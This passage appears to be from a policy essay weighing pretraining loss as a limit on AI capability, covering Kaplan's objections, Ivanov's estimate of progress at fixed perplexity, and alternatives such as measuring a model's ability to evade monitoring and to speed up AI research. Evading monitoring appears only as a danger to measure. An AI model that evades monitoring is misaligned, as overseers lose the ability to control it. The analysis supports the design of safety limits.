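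If every developer complied, the proposal would deal directly with the reverse mismatch, because developers would have to wait until the safeguards were ready before moving to the next level of ability. But they would need a reliable way to tell when they had reached a limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, together with other measurements. A limit would be a level below which the loss may not fall. In his December reply, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit.

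The main weakness of a limit based on loss is that loss doesn't capture what a model learns in later training. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), which summarises Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while its o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

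Kaplan also warned that a developer could alter the measured loss by changing how it trains or tests a model. A limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their levels.

A flawed limit might still delay progress long enough to be useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this also applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

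Suppose an automated AI researcher would arrive in 15 months at the present speed of progress, and a developer needs 24 months to isolate its networks. At 52% of that speed, the researcher would arrive in about 29 months, and the networks would be ready five months early instead of nine months late. At 75%, it would arrive in 20 months, and the networks would still be four months late. The benefit of slowing down would shrink further if developers moved the people and computers this freed into reinforcement learning.

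Supporters of the measure accept many of these objections. Mowshowitz agrees that perplexity misses at least half the picture and is hard to compare between companies, but he still wants every developer to publish it. He thinks the change from one of a company's models to the next matters most at first.

Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to game all three, and the last two relate more directly to the dangers that the limits are meant to prevent. But they are hard to measure. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so developers who had agreed to stop when the pace of progress doubled could have argued about whether Anthropic had passed the limit or barely started towards it.
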